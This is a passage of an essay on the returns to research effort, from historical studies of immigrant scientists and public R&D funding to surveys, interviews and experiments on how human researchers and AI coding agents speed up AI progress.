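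### Soviet mathematicians in America

Sixty years later, another migration had a very different result. The Soviet government had long restricted contact with foreign mathematicians, and Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, American experts on integral equations therefore faced many more Soviet newcomers than American statisticians did. Borjas and Doran used this difference to measure the newcomers' effect in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*.

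One study counted 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States, where 29,392 were already active. The newcomers increased the total by only about 1 per cent, but between 1992 and 2008 they published on average 20 more papers each than the Americans did.

The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive. They wrote fewer highly influential papers and were more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total number of papers.

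New knowledge did arrive, and the share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem that had puzzled him for 20 years.

Moser and colleagues suggest that mathematicians were competing for journal space and other resources that could not grow quickly. If the journals in a subject print 1,000 papers a year and newcomers start writing 100 of them, everyone else's total falls to 900, even if all the papers are better than before. The patent office does not limit how many patents it grants in this way. University posts were also limited. Citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of newly hired mathematics faculty in 1991–92, while unemployment among new American PhDs reached 12 per cent.

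The two results are compatible. The people already in the field did not become more productive in either case. American chemistry gained because new inventors could enter, whereas a mathematics department that hired a Soviet professor often had one fewer post for someone else. Limited journal space makes the benefit of new researchers look smaller than it is, but a shortage of posts actually reduces it, because people who lose their jobs may stop doing research.

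AI conferences have expanded, so AI researchers don't face the same shortage of space for papers. But compute for experiments is limited, as university posts are, because newcomers who arrive without extra chips have to share what their colleagues already use.

### Grants decided by luck

Azoulay and colleagues studied the effect of added funding at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Committees of scientists rank the grant applications in their own specialities. The institute responsible for a disease then combines these rankings and funds applications from the top until its money runs out. It treats each committee's fifth-ranked application equally, even if one committee received much better applications, so luck affects which applications just miss the cut-off.

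The researchers illustrate this with ten applications near the cancer institute's cut-off, each for $2 million, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology. If chance decided, each subject could expect 2.5 grants, worth $5 million. In the example, tumour physiology gets three grants, a windfall of $1 million, and cell signalling gets two, leaving it $1 million short. Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls for grants awarded between 1980 and 2005 and followed company patents until 2012.

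An extra $10 million of NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. The central estimate implies an elasticity of 0.44, meaning that one per cent more funding brought 0.44 per cent more patents. NIH paid for only 28 per cent of American medical research in 2008, so the elasticity for all research effort could be higher.

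The patent count included related company patents that did not cite any NIH research, so it would not have risen if public money had merely replaced private research. The study also compared funded grants within 25 places of the cut-off and found that those with better rankings did not lead to significantly more papers or patents. This suggests that the next few projects were about as good as the last few that received money, though the comparison did not cover projects much further down the list.

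Patents took years to appear, and approved drugs were much rarer. Among grants from the early 1980s, 20 per cent led to research cited in a patent within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the researchers expected the figure to be almost 40 per cent. But even after 20 years, fewer than 5 per cent of grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. About half of the resulting patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address, so a study that looked only at the intended disease would have missed them.

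### The cost of changing topics

The NIH windfalls paid for projects that scientists had already proposed, but expanding a particular topic may also require persuading scientists to change what they work on. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers measured how scientists respond when NIH offers money for research on topics it has chosen. In an earlier draft, he estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which he considered small, took four times the usual funding, or about $1 million more a year (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The elasticity of science*, 2018).

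The published version also concludes that changing topics is expensive, but Myers found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*, scientists are much more responsive when the new topic is close to their current work. They may have good reason to stay close, since Hill, Yin and colleagues found in millions of papers and patents that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work.

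If the same is true of AI, a sudden increase in funding would at first produce a proportionally smaller increase in research. Laboratories would compete for people who already have the right skills, and newcomers from other fields would do less influential work until they learned the subject.

### Government research and productivity

Clancy warns in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the results of one programme may not apply to public research as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore studied five large American agencies together in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They identified 257 significant changes in the agencies' research budgets between 1947 and 2019, and read budget documents, speeches and newspapers to find out why each happened. They excluded 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research in the 2009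 stimulus package. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as landing people on the moon.

Fieldhouse and Mertens measured how government research funding affected business productivity, meaning output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They expressed research as a stock, which is accumulated past spending minus depreciation. When new funding for civilian agencies raised the government's total research stock by 1 per cent, productivity did not change significantly for several years. It then rose slowly and was about 0.2 per cent higher after 15 years.

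The delay has several parts. Spending peaked about six years after the budget decision, and the research stock peaked after eight to ten years. The number of researchers rose by up to 0.5 per cent after three to eight years, and the number of new science and engineering PhDs rose by about 1 per cent after ten. An index of valuable patents also rose before productivity did.

Some of the gain did not come from research. State and local governments also built more schools, universities and roads after these funding increases. After Fieldhouse and Mertens removed the effect of this construction, the elasticity of productivity with respect to the total research stock was 0.11. For the civilian stock alone, which is about half the total, it was 0.06.

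This small elasticity is consistent with their very high estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent a year, because the civilian research stock averaged only 3.9 per cent of national output. In an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year, adding 1 per cent to that stock would cost $0.39 billion. If output then rose by 0.06 per cent, the gain would be $0.6 billion a year, a return of about 150 per cent. Yet doubling the stock would raise productivity by only about 4 per cent. Research can therefore be an excellent investment even when much more of it would speed up growth only modestly.

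Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain in business productivity within 15 years from extra spending on defence research, although these estimates were very uncertain. Much of the extra money went to product development, and secrecy can prevent companies from using the results. AI laboratories that keep their methods secret may similarly improve their own systems without helping anyone else's research.

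The main result for civilian research hardly changed when Fieldhouse and Mertens put back the 46 excluded budget changes, or when they left out NASA. But their data cover only 74 years, which contain fewer than five separate 15-year periods. They acknowledge that estimates over periods that long can seem more certain than they are.

### Professors who joined AI companies

Many AI professors have left universities for companies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied departures between 2004 and 2018. Students from the universities that lost professors later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them.

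Earlier departures in other fields also harmed students. Borjas and Doran describe research by Waldinger, which found that after leading scientists left Nazi Germany, their doctoral students did worse, but the output of the colleagues who stayed did not fall.

Gofman and Jin's results do not show how AI progress responds to research effort, because start-ups are a poor measure of improvement in AI systems. Professors who join companies also usually continue to do research, often with many more chips, so total research may increase even as the university's students lose a teacher. The departures were also not random, because companies choose whom to hire.

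A better test would copy the NIH study. Public computing centres could record which AI projects narrowly won or missed an allocation of chips, and researchers could later check which projects produced techniques that developers used. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, also changed access to compute for political reasons. But an unaffected comparison group is hard to find, because laboratories could stockpile chips or rent them abroad, and techniques spread between countries.

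### How far the results apply to AI

The four studies that measured output after an increase in researchers or money differ most in what they counted:

| Study | What increased | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues | German chemists in 60 American fields | 31% more patents by American inventors | Largest after about 20 to 30 years |
| Borjas and Doran | 336 mathematicians, about 1% of the American total | Little evidence of growth in total output | Output followed until 2008 |
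| Azoulay and colleagues | A few NIH grants per research area | Elasticity of 0.44 for company patents | Often ten years or more |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Government research stock, by 1% | 0.2% higher business productivity | About 15 years |

These studies support the view that more research can cause more innovation, especially when new people and equipment can follow. None of them measured practical AI progress or the effect of a very large increase. If the elasticity of 0.44 stayed constant, ten times the NIH funding would bring about 2.7 times as many patents. But that estimate comes from research areas that won or lost a few grants, a change too small to reveal the kind of limit Trammell describes on how far research can be divided.

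The delays are even less likely to apply to an AI company, which doesn't have to wait for Congress to approve a budget or for a drug to pass clinical trials, and can test a new training method within days. However, a company that increased its research effort tenfold within months would have little time to build data centres. The extra researchers might then be short of computing power, much as the Soviet mathematicians were short of posts because they arrived much faster than universities could create them.

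## What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts has asked researchers to imagine the past decade of AI research with half as many people working on it. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, mostly about when AI will outperform people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

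AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the exact wording of the questions. One asked respondents to imagine that a field with 1,000 researchers had instead had 500 of the same quality over the past decade, and to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have improved. Other questions halved the funding, the work on training data, the progress in algorithms or the fall in hardware costs. The survey gave each person a random selection of its questions, so fewer than 738 people answered each one. These were the median answers in 2022:

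| Change over the past decade | Median loss of progress | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25% | 0.42 |
| Half the funding | 35% | 0.62 |
| Half the work on training data | 50% | 1.0 |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 50% | 1.0 |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% | Not comparable |

The elasticities follow from the equation

remaining progress = 0.5^elasticity.

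The median respondent thought that with half as many researchers, 75 per cent of the progress would remain, which implies an elasticity of about 0.42. If the same elasticity applied to increases, twice as many researchers would bring 33 per cent more progress, and ten times as many would bring 2.6 times as much.

The hardware question has no comparable elasticity because its scenario is one in which costs fell half as much on a logarithmic scale. Hardware would have been four times as expensive as it really was by the end of the period, but only about twice as expensive on average. The larger loss may therefore partly reflect a larger change.

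### What a loss of 25 per cent implies

Someone who answers 25 per cent could believe either that research produces half of all progress, with output proportional to effort, or that it produces all progress, with a λ of 0.42. If the contributions of research and other people's work add up, halving research effort would reduce progress by 25 per cent in both cases. But ten times the effort would make progress 5.5 times as fast in the first case and 2.6 times as fast in the second. The survey did not ask what share of progress came from research, so its answers can't be used to tell these cases apart.

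The answer also depends on how respondents measure progress. Suppose the number of researchers had been growing by 30 per cent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. A field with half as many researchers would reach each staff size 2.6 years later. If researchers were the only input, the Jones equation implies this field would finish the decade at most 2.6 years behind, whatever the values of λ and β. A respondent who measures progress in years might therefore answer "about 25 per cent" because of how fast the field has grown, without having any opinion about diminishing returns.

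Memories of past progress are similarly hard to interpret. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 60 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey thought their area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17 per cent thought the first half was faster. This suggests that research effort grew faster than ideas became harder to find. But growth in computing power may also explain the faster progress, and the median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so most were comparing two short periods and remembered the later one better.

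### Overlapping inputs and odd answers

The five losses add up to 220 per cent because the inputs overlap. Researchers develop algorithms, and funding pays for both researchers and chips. The percentages are therefore not shares of the credit for progress.

Some of the answers fit together despite the overlap. Halving algorithmic progress was estimated to reduce AI progress twice as much as halving the number of researchers, which makes sense if half the researchers would still have made about three quarters of the algorithmic progress. The answer about funding is harder to explain. Halving funding would roughly halve the data work and also reduce the number of researchers and chips, so it should reduce progress at least as much as halving the data work alone. Yet the median estimated loss was 35 per cent for funding and 50 per cent for data. Respondents may have assumed that laboratories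 would cut their least useful projects first, or that much of the data came from people whom laboratories did not pay. Different people may also have answered the two questions.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents again considered the fall in computing costs most important, and thought halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have had the least effect. Algorithmic progress had ranked much higher in 2022. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have persuaded some researchers that scale mattered more than new methods, but the change could also be due to chance.

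Opinions about every input varied widely. Grace and colleagues conclude that all five contributed substantially, and that the answers are evidence against the common view that cheap computing was the dominant cause of progress. They also found many more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Taken literally, an answer of 100 per cent for researcher effort means that 500 researchers would have achieved nothing in ten years. A respondent who gave that answer might have thought the question asked how much progress would remain, and meant that none would be lost.

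Someone could sincerely answer 0 per cent, for example because they think a shortage of chips left half the researchers with nothing useful to do. Discarding the extreme answers would therefore remove some real opinions along with the mistakes. The median is safer than the mean, since a few extreme answers barely move it. A single answer of 100 per cent makes it impossible to average the elasticities, because it implies an infinite elasticity.

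AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The results in that report are about when AI will outperform people and how dangerous it could be, so they don't show whether researchers have changed their minds about the effect of halving inputs.

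### Interviews about automated research

Automation might have a much larger effect than halving a field. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has that person's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labour. Its computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate, and it has enough additional chips to run the copies.

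The interviews took place in March 2024. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone and how much faster AI would progress overall:

| Researcher | Speed-up of one project | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for three years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times |
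| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for three years' worth, about 3 times for ten years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for three years' worth, 5 to 10 times for ten years' worth |

Forethought gives an overall range of 2 to 20 times. If the elasticity of 0.42 from the 2022 survey held for such a large increase, 900 times the labour would make progress about 17 times as fast, near the top of that range. A twofold speed-up would imply an elasticity of only about 0.1. Neither number applies strictly to adding researchers, since the copies are also faster than people.

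Most of the five researchers said the main bottleneck was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments at their company were already waiting for chips. Another doubted that the work could easily be divided among more engineers, because they might spend their time reviewing each other's code. Trammell makes a similar argument about the limits of dividing research, but expects AI copies to coordinate better than people do.

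The researchers disagreed most about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Their estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5 per cent to fivefold. One thought that dividing resources better between teams would speed up a project by 5 per cent, and another thought it might make a project 10 to 100 times faster. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a bug. A programming error usually shows up in a small run, but a badly chosen question can waste an entire experiment, and one researcher expected large savings from avoiding such mistakes.

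Smaller experiments would use less computing power, but they don't always predict results at scale. One researcher suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested it only on the older models could have abandoned a valuable technique. Fine-tuning and writing better prompts depend less on computing power. One researcher said that a shortage of skilled people limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of computing power does, so additional AI labour could help there immediately.

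The researchers in the table also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up at first but much less over a longer period, which would make sense if the copies quickly used up the ideas that need few new chips. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speed-ups over longer periods. One interviewee thought that a new approach as important as the transformer would probably appear within three to ten years, and that AI labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work.

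Five people from Forethought's own professional network cannot represent the field. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Their answers are useful mainly for the reasons they gave. Epoch AI also interviewed researchers in 2024, asking what tasks make up AI research and when AI might take them over. A participant in a later forecasting study cited those interviews as some evidence that speeding up research a lot depends on novelty and open-ended planning. If so, AI that only writes code faster would leave an important part of the work to people.

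### A forecast of threefold acceleration

METR published that forecasting study, a pilot conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, in August 2025. The two organizations asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions, whether the pace of AI progress would more than triple.

The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the training compute of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The threshold was a two-year period before 2029 with at least as much growth in effective compute as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

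This is a demanding test of research, because effective compute also depends on spending on chips. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for example, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Tripling that pace on a logarithmic scale would require growth of about 2,460-fold a year. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 550-fold a year, nearly six times its old pace on the same scale. The forecasters thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that faster progress would most likely come from improvements made after the main training run.

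The median expert put the chance of reaching the threshold at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 per cent. METR then asked what they would expect if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, rising to 20.5 per cent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts METR asked thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

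With so few participants, one or two could change a median considerably, and METR calls the results only suggestive. METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is below the threshold, but it relies on test scores instead of effective compute, and Anthropic withheld the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

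### Researchers as judges of research

People who do AI research know about failed experiments and unpublished methods that outsiders can't count. They can also judge whether a colleague would soon have made the same discovery, which the halved-effort question requires. But AI Impacts recruits people through their publications, and it thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it covers. Engineers who keep a paid service running and hobbyists who adapt open models are even less likely to be included, so the respondents have little direct knowledge of how much those people contribute.

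*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about their field. If that optimism led researchers to overstate the effect of halving their effort, the true elasticity would be below 0.42. However, researchers rated their own effort as the least important input in 2022 and among the least important in 2023. These low ratings could reflect a different bias, because many university researchers have few chips and may overestimate what more chips would have achieved after seeing the shortage hold back their own projects.

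The wording of a question can also change the answers a great deal. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but it didn't give AI an even chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116, although the two events seem almost the same. AI Impacts could check the halved-effort question by asking other respondents how much more progress twice as many researchers would have made. If the first group says half as many researchers would have made 25 per cent less progress, a consistent answer from the second group would be about 33 per cent more.

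Expertise in AI does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In a survey from late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI models' test results had exceeded most forecasters' short-term expectations. Forecasters can learn from such errors once the results arrive, but respondents to the halved-effort question can't check their answers, because there is no decade with half as many researchers for comparison.

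## What happens when laboratories add AI labour

Since 2025, however, AI companies have been adding labour to their research in the form of coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. These agents now do much of the programming in AI research. If progress were proportional to research labour, it should have become much faster. The effect of agents is hard to isolate, because staff and chips grew over the same period and there is no comparison group of leading laboratories without agents. Still, this is the closest example we have of a sudden, large increase in research effort, and we can trace the extra work from code to accepted changes, released products and more capable models.

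### From code to released software

The early stages are the best documented. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Microsoft's records helped to show who had started using which AI tools. The economists matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared how their output changed. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. This is the combined effect of adopting all three:

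| Stage | Output as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared program) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which implies a severe bottleneck. If new code and reviewers' effort start out equally important and review effort stays fixed, doubling the amount of code would raise the number of accepted changes by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

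Even the additional releases may have achieved little. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the economists can't tell which from the data. This last loss may not apply to AI research, since a laboratory can use a better training method without having to attract customers first. The earlier losses probably do apply, because somebody has to decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results.

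*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows where the extra work piles up at one mid-sized software company, using the records of 802 of its developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

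AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which compared new users only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with practice. In the month-by-month estimates, output was 1.5 times its old level three months after adoption and twice its old level after nine.

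The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of people reviewing changes grew only 1.5-fold while the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, as automated reviews took the place of human ones. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues could not measure how much the added code was worth.

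Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company did not limit AI use and encouraged people to experiment, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Reviewers at AI developers also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found traces of AI authorship in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the study period. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, with or without AI help. The 17 per cent is probably too low, because AI-written code isn't always labelled. Public code also reveals little about secret research.

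### Trials of time saved

Counting code is a poor way to measure time saved, because AI tends to produce more code for the same task. METR instead compared how long tasks took experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. In its first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

METR (2026) reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new participants took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

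METR considers the new data unreliable and the true gain probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

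Surveys include people the trial missed, but they rely on self-assessment. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median self-reported gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold. METR's first trial had shown that such estimates can be badly wrong. The surveys and the trial therefore probably err in opposite directions, so the range for the true effect is wide.

### What the laboratories report

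Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures about AI's part in their own work. They come from *When AI Builds Itself*, a 2026 Anthropic article, a later Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* and launch announcements:

| Company | Figure | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote |
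| Anthropic | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision |
| Anthropic | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers |
| OpenAI | "Research intern" goal reached in September 2026 | Well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction |
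| OpenAI | 100-fold growth in six months | Share of research compute used to run coding agents internally |

The companies made all these measurements themselves, and each measures something different. The share of code is the easiest to misread. If Claude writes 80 of every 100 lines, engineers might be producing five times as much code as they could by hand, or the same amount with less typing. Even eight times as many lines may not mean much more research, since in Demirer and colleagues' data 17 times as many lines went with 1.3 times as many releases.

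Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads is closer to the quantity we want. If this work used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none, they could do everything else about 35 per cent faster. Help from Claude with the other 74 per cent would raise this figure, and time spent supervising Claude would lower it. The index's rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that the pace of progress has not doubled in a sustained way. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings, so any bias in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the index.

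OpenAI's research intern is a threshold for what a system can do, and reaching it doesn't show how often researchers rely on the system. The company says that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The 100-fold growth in coding agents' share of computing measures an input, and a share that grew that much must have started at 1 per cent or less. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on this computing is still small compared with spending on researchers and experiments.

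Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided between uses, and how much of the research budget goes to equipment instead of people. If AI were replacing research labour, for example, salaries would probably make up a shrinking share of the budget. Each measure has weaknesses, but together they would make it harder to mistake a large increase in code for a large increase in discoveries.

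### Agents with an open question

Most tests of AI research ability give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

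Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional chips for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

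Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain the failure. A lack of criticism doesn't explain it either, because the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running the better experiments they needed. More labour of this kind would have produced more code and more drafts without improving the research plan.

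Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, but both companies have released stronger models since then. Choosing well at a single step is easier than planning a project over several days, in which one bad choice can spoil everything that follows. This may explain why the failures seem to conflict with Anthropic's report that Claude made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time.

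### More agents on one problem

Researchers can test the returns to AI labour directly by giving the same problem to different numbers of agents, much as Trammell proposed for finding how far research can be divided. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 100 copies of a small model on 12 tasks, which ranged from speeding up programs for AI chips to turning a mathematical proof into computer code. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best result.

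When the agents worked independently, 50 of them achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 achieved. As with research ideas whose values follow a bell curve, the best of N agents, for large N, exceeds the average by only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, a margin that grows very slowly with N.

Wang and colleagues found that ten separate teams of ten agents did better than 100 independent agents or one large team. On the four tasks where they tried a single large team, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Members of a small team could build on each other's discoveries, and separate teams were less likely to settle on the same approach. On the mathematical proof, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19 out of 100, and the best of the ten teams scored 55. Averaged over all 12 tasks, the teams scored 27 per cent higher than the independent agents.

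This experiment shows that how agents are organised can matter more than how many there are. A laboratory might gain almost nothing by doubling its agents from 50 to 100, but could gain a lot by reorganising those 100. However, the study measured only tasks whose results could be scored reliably with little compute. A laboratory that had to test every candidate in a large training run would not have enough compute to test 100 and choose the best.

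*Agensh* (2026) went up to 1,024 agents, which worked together to reproduce existing software. On one program, pandoc, the share of tests that the copy passed after six hours rose as follows:

| Agents | Tests passed | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | – |
| 128 | 50.9% | 2.4 percentage points |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | 1.4 percentage points |

Adding agents kept improving the result, so they had not reached an absolute limit. But the elasticity was only about 0.08 up to 128 agents and 0.04 after that, compared with the 0.42 that AI researchers' answers implied for human effort. The last tests may be much harder to pass than the first, so test scores are not a natural measure of progress. Copying a program whose behaviour is already known is also easier to divide among agents than finding something new.

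In AI research tasks, the benefit of extra agents depends on whether they try different things. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks but achieved no gain in training nanochat, a small language model. On a closely related task, *AutoScientists* (2026) divided agents into teams for the model's structure, its optimiser and its training schedule. The teams' first improvement was a change that a single agent had never proposed in 100 attempts. This one discovery could be luck, but it fits Trammell's worry that identical copies tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

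*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of different numbers of research agents over time. The formula can help a laboratory choose between running many agents briefly and running a few for longer. It assumes diminishing returns, so the fit is not independent evidence of them.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speed-run

The NanoGPT speed-run, the public contest that produced Muon, allows a comparison of AI and human labour. METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April 2026. To judge what such work is worth, METR later proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

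METR started six expensive agent runs from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. It compared the results with an estimate that people need about 16 hours of labour, worth about $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. But even after more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons, up to which agents outperformed people, were between zero and $3,000. The best agents were therefore ahead of people only for about the first 1 per cent of improvement.

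METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit within its reach, so running the same agent again yields little more. A company therefore can't double its gain by repeating a successful run. The comparison also suggests that a better model could help much more than additional copies of the old one, because it might reach fruit that they could not.

The human cost is a rough estimate, based partly on interviews with two prolific contestants. METR also thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but moving the cost curves would not change the horizons much. METR tested agents working alone, which is a more serious limitation. A person who tells an agent where to look may do better than either could separately, and laboratories use most of their agents this way.

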